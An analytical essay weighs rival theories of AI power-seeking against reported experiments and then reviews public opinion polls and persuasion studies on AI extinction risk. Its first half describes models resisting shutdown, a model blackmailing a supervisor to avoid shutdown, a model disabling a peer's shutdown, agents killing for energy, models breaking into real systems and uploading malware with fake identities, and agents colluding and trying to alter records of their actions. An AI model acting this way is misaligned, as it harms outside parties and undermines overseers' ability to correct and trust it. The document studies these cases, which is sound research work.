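The rivalry version of the popular story predicts that trained AI systems will treat people as opponents even when their task gives them no reason to. Instrumental convergence predicts that a system will gather resources or avoid shutdown whenever doing so helps with its task, whatever that task is. The critics expect training and instructions to determine what a system does, so two systems in the same situation might behave quite differently.

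Behaviour alone often can't show which prediction came true, because it matters where the motive to seek resources or power came from. Researchers may have put it in the prompt (the model's instructions), or the model may have learned it in training. There may also have been no such motive, and an observer inferred one from behaviour that has a more ordinary explanation.

### Shutdown in the middle of a task

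The best-known test comes from Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems. As Thorstad describes in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), the team gave thirteen leading models a series of maths problems that they had to request one at a time. Partway through, a message warned that the next request would run a script to shut the model down. The team counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. The three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted between 88 and 95 per cent of the time.

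The researchers had not told these models to stay on, but they had told them to solve the problems, which a model can't do after it shuts down. When the researchers also told the models to allow shutdown, resistance fell to 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4's resistance fell to 2 per cent when they gave that instruction priority over "literally any other instruction".

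Researchers at Google DeepMind suspected that the models were confused about which instruction mattered more. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes how they built a similar test and ran each version 1,000 times on their own model, Gemini 2.5 Pro:

| Version of the test | Runs in which the model complied at once |
|---|---|
| No advance warning about shutdown | 7% |
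| Prompt tells the model to comply if a shutdown message appears | 84% |
| Prompt puts shutdown above every other instruction and explains how to comply | 100% |
| The same, but a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| Shutdown comes only after the model has finished its task | 100% |

The 7 per cent is less alarming than it looks, because the researchers counted anything except immediate compliance as a failure, including attempts to save work or hand in answers early. There were also signs that the model treated the shutdown message as a possible trick. In the version with an instruction to comply, its output in 89 per cent of the failures included speculation that the message was part of the challenge. The clearer instructions also worked on o3 and o4-mini, with no resistance in 500 runs of each version.

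The last two rows are the most useful for comparing the accounts. A model that valued its own survival should have resisted most when it was about to be wiped and replaced, and it should also have resisted after finishing its work. Gemini did neither. An agent that wants to keep running only to finish its task has no reason to resist once the task is done, so the result in the last row is what instrumental convergence predicts.

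This became the main point of dispute in the online discussion of the results. One commenter argued that the models had followed the logic of instrumental convergence, but that explicit instructions had outweighed it. Developers can't write an instruction against every harmful shortcut, so models might act on that logic where no instruction forbids it. A member of the DeepMind team distinguished a narrow form of convergence, in which a model stays on to finish its current task, from a general tendency to preserve itself that comes from training. The team member thought the tests gave no real evidence of the general tendency. The commenter replied that the argument required only the narrow form.

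The commenter seems right about what the argument requires. In Omohundro's example, the chess robot's reason for staying on was to play chess. But the critics also predicted that instructions would matter a great deal, and here a few sentences moved a model from almost never complying to always complying.

Thorstad gives four reasons not to infer much about catastrophes from the Palisade study: the models had no chance to cause serious harm, it was one study of one task, most of the resistance to shutdown came from Grok 4, and clearer instructions might stop even Grok 4 from resisting. The third reason holds only for the versions that told models to allow shutdown. Without that instruction, the three most capable of the thirteen models resisted almost every time.

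Thorstad also describes a 2025 test in which Claude 4, an Anthropic model, had access to fictional emails implying that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut the model down at 5 p.m. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. The researchers had set up both the threat of shutdown and the means of blackmail, though the model chose to blackmail the supervisor. This is more like hostility than anything in the maths tests, but the model threatened someone who planned to shut it down, so the test doesn't show ill will towards people in general.

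Some tests of this type also use prompts that emphasize how much the goal matters. According to Fortune (2026), another Google DeepMind team found that scheming for self-preservation dropped to almost nothing without such language. The team added that businesses almost never use it in their prompts.

### Protecting other machines

The same article describes an experiment that didn't stress goals. Researchers at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz gave models the chance to stop another model from being shut down, a behavior they call peer preservation. In one case, Google's Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism for a model it had a history of friendly interactions with.

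This behaviour seems to favour the rivalry version, whose weakest premise is that AI systems would come to see themselves as a side opposed to humans. It is harder to explain by instrumental convergence, unless the other model was useful for the task. A second Fortune article (2026) reports the researchers' possible explanations, which include an aversion to harming other agents and "something resembling AI solidarity". Models might have learned such behaviour from human writing, in which people protect their families and sometimes strangers.

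The researchers inferred this motive. If the models did learn from stories of people protecting strangers, they might protect a person for the same reason. Showing that machines were taking sides against people would require finding a model that sacrifices a person's interests for another machine but would not do so for a human colleague.

### Competing for energy, food and code

Few experiments give models something scarce to compete for. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) placed models in a grid world based on Sugarscape, a 1996 simulation in which simple agents compete for resources. Agents use energy every turn, collect more from certain squares, and die if they run out. They can also share energy, reproduce, or kill another agent to take its energy. The prompt lists these options but doesn't give the agent a goal.

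In the harshest version, two agents start next to each other with 20 units of energy each, and no other energy is available. Masumori and Ikegami ran this version with eight models from 2024 and 2025, then ran it again with one added sentence: "You are a player in a simulation game."

| Model | Trials with an attack | With an attack, after the added sentence | Trials with sharing, original prompt |
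|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.3% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 83.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 16.7% |
| GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Before one attack, an agent sent its victim an apology explaining that it needed energy to survive. Of all the experiments, this one comes closest to the resource-competition story, with agents killing for energy because there isn't enough for everyone. But five of the eight models never attacked, and Claude 3.5 Haiku usually gave energy away. All eight had the same need for energy and faced the same scarcity, so their behavior probably differed because of their training, as the critics would expect.

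The samples are also small. Every percentage is a multiple of one-sixth, which suggests six trials per condition, so GPT-4o probably went from five attacks to one. If the added sentence had no effect and those six attacks were randomly distributed across the twelve trials, a gap this wide would still occur about 8 per cent of the time.

Masumori and Ikegami conclude that models learn survival habits from human writing. They suggest that GPT-4o attacked less in the "game" version because it had taken the original threat seriously. It may instead have treated the original prompt, which mentioned death and killing, as the opening of a survival story and continued the story. They got similar behaviour with milder words for attacking, but the prompt still offered a choice between violence and starvation. No one told the agents to value survival, so the observers inferred that motive, though the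 prompt strongly suggested it.

In another version, the agents had to fetch treasure from the north. When the route was safe, seven of the eight models complied every time. When the agents were warned in the prompt that they would have to cross poison and would "die soon", four models complied in only a third of trials. Masumori and Ikegami describe this as survival overriding the task. In the theory of instrumental convergence, though, survival matters because it helps an agent complete its task, so an agent that gives up the task to survive is not a clear example. Refusing may also have been sensible. The three models that always complied despite the poison made only about half as much progress as on the safe route, so they may have died before reaching the treasure.

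The agents also did not always seek more energy. In a longer simulation where energy was plentiful, GPT-4.1 mini agents settled down once they had enough, while GPT-4o agents kept exploring. These agents had no open-ended goal like that of Bostrom's pi-calculating machine, which never has enough resources.

Newer models have handled scarcity more peacefully in at least one case. Y Combinator's *Agents in Games* (2026), from a start-up investor's research lab, describes 50 agents running on OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol in the video game Minecraft. Their only instruction was to build a thriving civilisation. They cut down almost every tree within reach in 90 seconds, and when food ran short they rationed it with a ledger, written rules and permits. Convergence predicts the rush for wood, since wood is useful for building almost anything in the game. The instruction probably explains much of the rationing,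 because robbing each other would have made it harder to build a thriving civilisation.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports experiments in which groups of Claude agents failed to coordinate, colluded, and sabotaged each other. Machine's *Anthropic agents launch "turf wars" and get locked into "conflict loops"* (2026) describes one in which the experimenters gave several agents incompatible instructions to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language. None knew at first that the others existed. Within four hours of noticing each other, they had concluded that their rivals were interfering on purpose, and they began shutting down each other's work.

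The shared program was rivalrous, since it couldn't be in two languages at once, and each agent treated the others as enemies. This matches the popular story of a conflict over resources. But the experimenters had created the conflict by giving incompatible orders, and the rivals were all Claude agents. If one of them had been a human programmer, the agents might have behaved the same way or stopped to ask. A test with a human rival would have been much more informative about the danger to people.

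### Break-ins during security tests

In 2026, some models caused harm outside the laboratory. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which Anthropic published in September, covers four incidents, involving seven runs of four Claude models, in which the models gained access to real organisations' systems. The models were doing a standard security exercise in which they had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The testers had told them they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake gave them access.

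In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. At one point, the model needed to pay for a service to open an account, so it tried to get money. When that failed, it found a free alternative. This is a small but clear example of an instrumental goal, because the model's task was to find some data and it sought money only to help with that task.

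Anthropic judged that the models had been reckless in pursuing their task and biased in how they read the evidence that the systems were real. To test this, the company restarted Mythos 5 from points partway through the incident and changed what it could see. When the evidence of real systems was clearer, the model more readily acknowledged that it might do harm, but it continued much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise included it. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

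The assessment found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between agents and no attempt at concealment in the four cases. Some of the models tried to stop the exercise, and an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after finding that it couldn't abort its task. These attempts to stop are evidence against a drive to stay active.

These incidents support the indifference version of the popular story in one respect, since they show that a capable system can harm outsiders without hostility because they are in the way of its task or useful for it. They don't show a system hoarding resources, resisting shutdown or treating people as an enemy. They are also weak evidence about systems with harmless tasks, because the testers had asked these systems to break into computers. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use.

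The motive to attack therefore came from the prompt, while the readiness to ignore outsiders probably came from training. Anthropic couldn't find a single root cause for that readiness, but extra alignment training reduced the biased reasoning. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 per cent of runs, compared with about 30 per cent for two newer models. The critics can point to the improvement as a sign that training matters, but the remaining rate would still be unacceptable for a human security tester.

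Anthropic's view of the motive changed over the summer. In July, it called the incidents closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, notes that the company told Congress in a letter, which it later walked back, that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration". By September, Anthropic had decided that it had relied too heavily on the models' accounts of what they believed. The same caution applies to the grid-world agent that said it was attacking to survive.

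In a fifth case, the UK government's AI Security Institute tested Mythos 5 with internet access deliberately switched on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. The finding about concealment doesn't extend to this case. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the model created fake identities to submit malicious code, and describes its behaviour as severe overreach and dishonesty.

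In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents were mainly trying to find out how an automated test scored them. Some risked failing their own task to gather information for the group, and agents looked for ways to alter records of their actions.

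So AI systems can act together on a large scale without anyone having planned it. The rivalry version requires this, and its critics might have doubted it. But these agents acted together in pursuit of a score. The investigators inferred that motive from a large body of messages and reasoning, which is better evidence than a single confession. The motive fits the idea of access as a means to an end, but it doesn't suggest that the agents wanted anything people need to live.

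### Low risk, for now

None of these systems came close to disempowering humanity, but that is reassuring about their motives only if they were capable of it. The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, examined whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments but lacked the means to make them highly robust. METR expected the robustness of such deployments to increase substantially within months.

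*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, by METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (October 2026), assessed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July. The reviewers' best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

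This matters for the comparison because the convergence argument is about capable agents. As in Carlsmith's example of the employee and the $10 million, an agent that is unlikely to get away with a theft has a reason not to try, whatever it wants. Both the critics and their opponents would therefore expect the absence of large power grabs so far.

Systems too weak to succeed might also try to gain power. Taylor (2026), in *Misguided power-seeking*, argues that training can give models a tendency to seek power for its own sake. Such a model might be good enough at hacking to carry out a dangerous step in a plan but too poor at judging plans to recognize that this one had no chance of success. If so, the first serious attempt to gain power could come from a system that the convergence argument doesn't describe, because that argument assumes a competent planner.

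### An experiment that would separate the accounts

In most of these tests, the prompt supplied the goal, so it is hard to tell whether the model was following instructions or pursuing a convergent means to its goal. A better experiment would train each of several copies of a model to have a different goal, such as proving theorems, writing short poems or running a simulated garden. Each copy would then come across computing power that it could take but that the prompt did not mention. The researchers would vary whether the computing power helped with the copy's goal and whether a person was relying on it.

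The accounts predict different patterns of taking:

| Account | Useful, unowned | Useful, a person relies on it | Useless, unowned | Useless, a person relies on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivalry | Often | Often | Rarely | Often |
| Instrumental convergence | Often | Often | Rarely | Rarely |
| The critics, if training has taught respect for people | Often | Rarely | Rarely | Rarely |
| Taylor's taste for power | Often | Often | Often | Often |

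The critics and the convergence argument predict different results in the second column, provided that the person cannot stop or punish the agent. The critics also predict that further training in respecting other people's property would lower the rate in that column, whatever the copy's goal. If the copies learned to leave a person's computer alone in familiar situations but took it in unfamiliar ones, that would support the worry Krakovna and Kramar tried to formalise, that good behaviour in training does not determine later behaviour.

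The hard part would be convincing the model that the person is real. Gemini often suspected a trick, and in Anthropic's simulated copy, the newer Claude models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the situation was simulated. A model that takes computing power from someone it believes to be fictional might not take it from a real person. Researchers could instead recruit volunteers who really were using the computers for their own work and had agreed to lose some of it. They would not tell the model about the agreement.

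## What polls show about public belief

Most Americans now tell pollsters that they worry about AI as a threat to humanity. Polls can count these people but are a poor way to learn what they think would happen. One might picture a robot uprising, another a terrorist using a chatbot, and a third Minsky's machine turning the Earth into computers.

### How many people are worried

The highest figure comes from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, released on 30 September 2026. It found that 73 per cent of American adults were very (38 per cent) or somewhat (35 per cent) concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Another 25 per cent were not so concerned or not concerned at all.

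The news outlet Politico asked about risk instead of concern in a poll of 2,064 American adults, which the polling firm Public First conducted online between 13 and 15 September. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17 per cent thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20 per cent saw a significant risk and 26 per cent a moderate one, for a total of 63 per cent who saw at least a moderate risk. Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) reports that 22 per cent saw a very small risk or none.

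Two other polls asked about control. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, also from September, found that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. In October, the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC found that about 8 in 10 adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About as many wanted the government to prioritise protecting workers. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 64 per cent of adults in the same poll thought AI was developing too fast, 27 per cent thought the pace was about right and 8 per cent thought it was too slow.

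These polls came during and just after an unusual few weeks in which an Anthropic researcher publicly resigned, accusing the company of "gambling with our lives", and Anthropic's chief executive called for a slowdown. Some of the concern may fade as these events leave the news.

Some of the growth in concern came before September. The polling company YouGov has asked Americans for several years whether they are concerned about AI causing the end of humanity, and it had already found this concern growing after March 2025. The growth since 2023 has been mostly among liberals. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42 per cent of liberals and 45 per cent of conservatives were concerned in 2023, compared with 61 per cent of liberals and 44 per cent of conservatives in September 2026. Politico's poll found a smaller political gap, with 70 per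 cent of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 60 per cent of those who voted for Donald Trump saying there was at least a moderate risk.

General unease about AI has not followed the same pattern as fear of extinction. Since 2021, Pew Research Center has asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned or more excited. The share who were more concerned rose from 37 per cent in 2021 to 52 per cent in 2023, and was still 52 per cent in June 2026. So people can become more afraid of extinction without becoming more uneasy about AI in general, although Pew's latest survey was too early to measure any effect of the September warnings.

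### Concern, risk and likelihood

Two earlier polls from 2026 produced much lower figures. The Argument, an online magazine, polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June, and about a quarter thought human extinction from AI was likely. Early in the year, YouGov asked about technology in general, and 41 per cent of Americans were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race. The table paraphrases the four questions:

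| Poll | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September | How concerned are you that future AI could threaten human survival? | 73% very or somewhat concerned |
| Politico, September | How great is the risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity? | 63% moderate or greater, including 37% significant or almost certain |
| YouGov, early 2026 | How concerned are you that a technology will end the human race? | 41% very or somewhat concerned |
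| The Argument, May to June | How likely is human extinction from AI? | About a quarter say likely |

The top and bottom rows are consistent. Someone who put the chance of extinction at 5 per cent could reasonably be very concerned and still call extinction unlikely. Politico's middle answer is hard to interpret because one person's "moderate" risk might be 5 per cent and another's 40.

The third row is stranger. AI is a technology, so anyone concerned that AI will end the human race should also be concerned that a technology will. The broader question should therefore get at least as many worried answers, but it got far fewer. Timing may explain part of the difference, because YouGov asked months before the September warnings. The verbs also differ. Quinnipiac asked whether AI "could potentially threaten" human survival, which is much easier to agree with than that something "will cause"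 the end of the human race. A question that names AI also reminds people of a particular danger they might not otherwise have thought of.

In Britain, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reports a similar rise in worry. On 10 September 2026, YouGov asked Britons whether AI ending all human life was "a realistic or unrealistic prospect". This is a different question again, because a prospect can be realistic without being likely.

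The answers a survey offers also affect its results. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys for Our World in Data. Pew lets people say they are equally concerned and excited, and 37 per cent did so in 2026, which left only 9 per cent who were more excited. Quinnipiac asked whether AI would do more good or more harm in people's daily lives, and 34 per cent chose good. The negative answers were almost the same, at 52 per cent for Pew and 53 per cent for Quinnipiac. The questions aren't identical, but it looks as if many people who are mildly positive about AI will choose a middle answer when they can. Roser found more negative than positive views in all five surveys, so opinion does seem to lean negative, though the margin varies.

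*What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025), a review for the Centre for the Governance of AI, warns that poll results depend heavily on framing, sampling and timing. It also distinguishes what people think about something from how they feel about it and what they do. These can differ widely. In The Argument's poll, about a quarter of voters thought human extinction was likely, but only 6 per cent ranked technology among their top two political issues. Those who expect extinction may seldom think about it except when a pollster asks. Some may also think that it is a long way off, or that voting can't prevent it.

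American answers do not represent opinion worldwide either. Dreksler and colleagues note that people in China and India are often more optimistic about AI than people in the United States and Britain.

### People misusing AI, or AI itself

Both the resource-competition story and the argument from instrumental convergence concern what AI systems would do of their own accord. In a Quinnipiac poll, however, 52 per cent of Americans were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33 per cent were more concerned about autonomous AI agents doing harm. Another 2 per cent volunteered that there would be no harm, and 12 per cent had no opinion.

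Although 73 per cent of adults were concerned about human survival, only 33 per cent chose autonomous agents as the bigger danger. Even if everyone in the smaller group was also concerned about survival, at least 40 per cent of adults were concerned without naming autonomous AI as the bigger danger. Many of them may have been thinking of a government or a terrorist group with an AI-designed weapon. That danger doesn't require an AI system with goals of its own, and none of the theorems applies to it.

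However, people had to choose, so the 52 per cent would include anyone who is very worried about misuse and slightly less worried about autonomous agents. The CBS poll suggests that there are many such people. The answer chosen by the 33 per cent, "autonomous AI agents doing harm", covers a machine that hates people, one that ignores them and one that makes a terrible mistake, so it doesn't separate the rivalry version of the popular story from the indifference version, or either from an accident.

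Many people do see AI as a competitor for work. Ortutay and Sanders quote Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota whose main concern is losing his job to self-driving trucks that run day and night. The job is rivalrous, since Theusch and a truck can't both have it. But the motive for replacing him would belong to a haulage company trying to save money, much as Google, and not its computers, wanted the water in The Dalles. If a pollster asked Theusch whether AI would compete with humans for what they need to live, he might well agree, meaning that it would compete for wages.

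### What people picture

Open questions might reveal more than multiple-choice ones. In an early attempt, *Scary Robots* (2019), Cave, Coughlan and Dihal surveyed 1,078 people in Britain and asked those who had heard of AI how they would describe it to a friend. Of the 622 who answered, 42 per cent described computers doing something like thinking or learning, and 25 per cent mentioned robots. A few dozen wrote little more than "scary" or "creepy".

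Cave and colleagues then presented eight short predictions. One, labelled "Uprising", was that AI might enable computers to become more powerful than us. Forty-four per cent of respondents had come across this idea and 45 per cent were concerned about it. Thirty per cent thought it likely to come true, while 16 per cent thought it unlikely. More respondents (51 per cent) were concerned about relying too much on machines and being replaced by them in jobs and relationships.

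The prediction doesn't include a rebellion, though its label suggests one. It includes no motive for the computers and leaves open what they would do with their power, so both Bostrom and a fan of the *Terminator* films could have agreed with it.

In a much larger study, *From tools to thieves* (2025), Cheng, Lee and colleagues asked Americans for the best metaphor for how AI works, in the form "AI is like … because …". They collected 11,790 usable answers between May 2023 and August 2024 and sorted most of them into 20 categories with the help of software that groups texts by meaning. The most common were a tool (10 per cent), a brain (10 per cent), a search engine (9 per cent), an assistant (8 per cent) and a robot (8 per cent).

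None of the 20 categories is a rival for resources. The closest is the thief, with 57 answers (0.5 per cent), but this thief takes other people's writing, art and jobs. Another 2 per cent of answers compared AI to a living thing that grows and might escape human control, and 2 per cent compared it to an animal, in one case a tame wolf.

More people may think of AI as a rival than these answers suggest. Cheng and colleagues asked how AI works, and a person who fears a war over electricity might still answer that it works like a search engine. About a tenth of the metaphors fitted none of the categories, and some people who compared AI to a robot may have had a hostile one in mind. The answers were also collected before the break-ins and warnings of 2026.

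The study complicates the idea that the rivalry version draws its appeal from picturing AI as human. In the 2016 experiment by Yogeeswaran and colleagues, viewers felt most threatened by a robot that looked human and was said to outperform people. In the metaphors, however, human likeness tended to go with warmth. People who described AI as a person mostly described a friend, a teacher or an assistant, and such descriptions became more common over the period. People who picture AI as a person therefore don't necessarily picture an enemy, and whether they do may depend on whether it seems to be on their side.

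### Why some people reject the danger

Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* comes closer to asking for reasons. In 2023, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, found that 59 per cent of Americans agreed and 26 per cent disagreed. It then asked a new sample of 1,101 people to explain their answers, and sorted the explanations of the 342 who disagreed. An explanation could fall under several headings:

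| Reason for disagreeing | Share of the 342 |
|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 36% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
| People will control AI | 8.8% |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% |
| AI is not capable of it (not sentient or autonomous, for example) | 5% |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% |

Many of the answers in the top row were probably a result of the sentence's wording, which leads people to compare AI with nuclear war. Someone who writes that AI is less dangerous than nuclear war may still think AI is quite dangerous.

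Only a small minority disputed anything the formal arguments address. One person thought AI unlikely to "have a reason to take over" because it doesn't experience emotion. This is a fair objection to the rivalry version but not to the convergence argument, which doesn't depend on emotion. Another didn't see why people couldn't simply shut off the computer, a question the shutdown theorems were meant to answer. A third thought "pandemics and resource wars" much more realistic threats than AI. This person saw conflict over resources as an alternative to the danger from AI, not as a form of it.

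Rethink Priorities sorted the reasons people gave for rejecting the danger but not the reasons of those who believed in it, many of whom simply repeated that AI was risky. The resource-competition story, if people hold it, would be among the unsorted reasons. Pew Research Center's *How Americans think about artificial intelligence* includes worried people's own explanations, but these are about AI in daily life, and people's reasons for that worry could be quite different from their reasons for fearing extinction.

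None of the studies cited here counts competition for resources as a separate reason for expecting AI to harm humanity, so it is unknown how common the story is among the public. Its presence in films and online arguments shows only that some people tell it. A pollster could ask everyone who saw at least a moderate risk to describe how the disaster would happen, then count how many descriptions involved AI systems taking energy, land or materials. The pollster would also have to ask why the systems took them, because "it needs our electricity" could describe either a hostile rival or an indifferent machine that can use the power.

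### What experts have heard of

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people who work on AI, mostly academics, with some engineers and about ten AI safety researchers. Only 21 per cent knew the researchers' argument, instrumental convergence, well or fairly well. Field's abstract describes this as the share who had heard of the term, but that share was at least 37 per cent. The other 63 per cent had either never heard of it or had only heard of it. Among academics, this unfamiliar group was 70 per cent.

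Experts can accept the idea of instrumental convergence without knowing the term. About half of them (51 per cent) agreed that drives for self-preservation and control would "spontaneously emerge" in sufficiently advanced AI systems. But that statement doesn't quite describe instrumental convergence, because a drive that emerges spontaneously sounds like the inner urge that Bostrom wanted to keep out of the argument. The experts who agreed may have had either idea in mind.

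Field found that expert opinion fell into two clusters. Some experts saw AI as a tool that people can control, and others saw it as an agent that people may be unable to control. Among those familiar with instrumental convergence, 29 per cent agreed that future AIs will be "tools without their own goals or drives", compared with 41 per cent of those less familiar with it. Field suggests that some skepticism comes from not knowing the research.

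The evidence for this is thin. If the familiar group was the 21 per cent who knew the term well or fairly well, it had about 23 members, and the gap would have closed if three more of them had agreed with the statement. Only about 10 per cent of the people Field contacted responded, and those already interested in AI safety may have been more willing to respond. Worry about AI could also lead people to read about instrumental convergence, rather than result from reading about it. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a fellowship for people working on these risks. Some skeptics, such as Thorstad and Gallow, also know the argument very well.

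Field says the second cluster compares future AI systems to a species instead of a tool. None of the nine survey statements mentioned a species, so this is Field's interpretation. If it is right, some worried experts picture AI as the rivalry version of the popular story does. Other experts objected to that picture. Asked for the top misconception about catastrophic risk, one named the idea that AI will become conscious and try to eliminate humans, as in many films. Another thought the most pressing risk was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways", which is close to what most of Quinnipiac's respondents chose. Experts and the public may differ more in the words they have for their fears than in what they fear.

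### Reasons found afterwards

Even a perfect survey of reasons could also mislead because, as Rethink Priorities acknowledges, people may find their reasons after making up their minds. Suppose a woman feels uneasy about AI because a chatbot once sounded disturbingly human. When a pollster asks why she is worried, she remembers an article about data centres and answers that AI will use up the electricity. She isn't lying, and she may believe it from then on, but it didn't cause her worry. Likewise, someone who is unworried because they like using AI may say, when asked about extinction, that people can always switch it off.

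The political trend in YouGov's polls gives some reason to suspect that this is common. Nothing in the resource-competition story or the theorems should appeal more to liberals than to conservatives, and in 2023 the two groups were about equally worried. By September 2026 they were 17 points apart. Liberals may have met better arguments in the meantime, but it seems at least as likely that many people on both sides followed politicians and commentators they trusted, while President Trump was dismissing the warnings. If so, they would give an argument when asked, but it would reveal little about why they believed what they did.

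This can happen to researchers too. Someone who was first frightened by a story about a rival species might later learn the theorems and cite them instead as the reason for the same fear.

A stated reason can also be sincere but matter little, because a person may have several reasons. Rethink Priorities points out that people might still reject the statement even if someone answered their stated objection. Likewise, people who accept the statement might still accept it if their stated reason no longer held. If the woman learned that fusion power had made electricity almost free and was just as worried the next day, then either electricity had never been her reason or her other reasons were enough to worry her.

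## Which arguments change people's minds

Polls record what people believe at one moment. To find out what changes those beliefs, researchers have to give people an argument or a message and see how they respond. Several have done this with AI risk, but they looked for different kinds of change. A person might come to believe that AI is dangerous, understand why researchers think so, or want to do something about it, and any of these can happen without the others.

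### Ten arguments and one about music

In 2024, Katja Grace and Nathan Young surveyed about 570 Americans in four rounds. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes the results. Each person estimated how likely very advanced AI was to cause human extinction or substantially disempower humanity. They then read one argument for the danger, said whether they understood it, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and gave the estimate again.

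In the largest round, with 500 people, 20 per cent raised their estimate, 15 per cent lowered it and 65 per cent kept it the same. The average estimate rose by about 1.3 percentage points, from 24 per cent. This is weak evidence that the arguments had any effect. If people who changed their estimate were equally likely to raise or lower it, a gap at least this wide between the two groups would occur about 7 per cent of the time.

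In the first round, by contrast, Grace and Young listed counterarguments under each argument, and 21 people lowered their estimate, 7 raised it and 12 left it alone. Chance would produce a split this uneven only about 1 per cent of the time. Many of those who lowered their estimate also said they found the argument fairly compelling. Grace and Young concluded that the counterarguments had caused the fall, because estimates rose overall in later rounds without them. They are probably right, but the first round had only 40 people, and a better test would have shown the counterarguments to a random half of the participants in a single round.

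One of the eleven texts was a decoy. The survey introduced it as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but it argued only that AI might contribute a lot to music production. It ranked third lowest at raising estimates but third highest for being compelling. In the forum discussion of *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, a commenter pointed out that it may simply have been a good argument about music. If so, a high rating for being compelling doesn't show that a text convinced people of any danger.

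### Rival species and unwanted goals

The other ten texts came from AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*. They fell into rough groups according to how much they raised people's estimates:

| Effect on estimates | Argument | What it claims |
|---|---|---|
| Highest | Human non-alignment | AI may give some people the power to bring about a future that others would find catastrophic |
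| Highest | Catastrophic tools | AI will speed up the development of other dangerous technologies and put them in more hands |
| Highest | Loss of control via speed | Events may move too fast for people to influence them |
| Middle | Second species | Humans dominate other animals through superior abilities, and AI will be like a species with abilities superior to ours |
| Middle | Competent non-aligned agents | AI systems will pursue goals at odds with human welfare, and be competent enough to gain the power to achieve them |
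| Middle | Loss of control via inferiority | People will hand most decisions to AI systems because the systems decide better |
| Low | Powerful black boxes | Nobody understands how AI systems work inside, so they may have undesired effects on a huge scale |
| Low | Multi-agent dynamics | AI will intensify competition that can end badly for everyone |
| Low | Large impacts | AI will change a great deal, and big changes tend to bring big risks |
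| Lowest | Expert opinion | Well-placed experts see a substantial chance of disaster |

The second species argument is closest to the rivalry version of the popular story, and the one about competent non-aligned agents is closest to the researchers' argument. The two were about equally persuasive, so these results give no reason to think that arguments about rivalry persuade people better than arguments about goals. The arguments about losing control were at least as persuasive, and the one about speed was more so.

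The ranking is fragile because each text had few readers. The study split 500 people among eleven texts, so about 45 people read each one. If the overall percentages held for a typical text, about nine of its readers raised their estimate and seven lowered it, so different answers from a few people could have moved an argument from one group to another.

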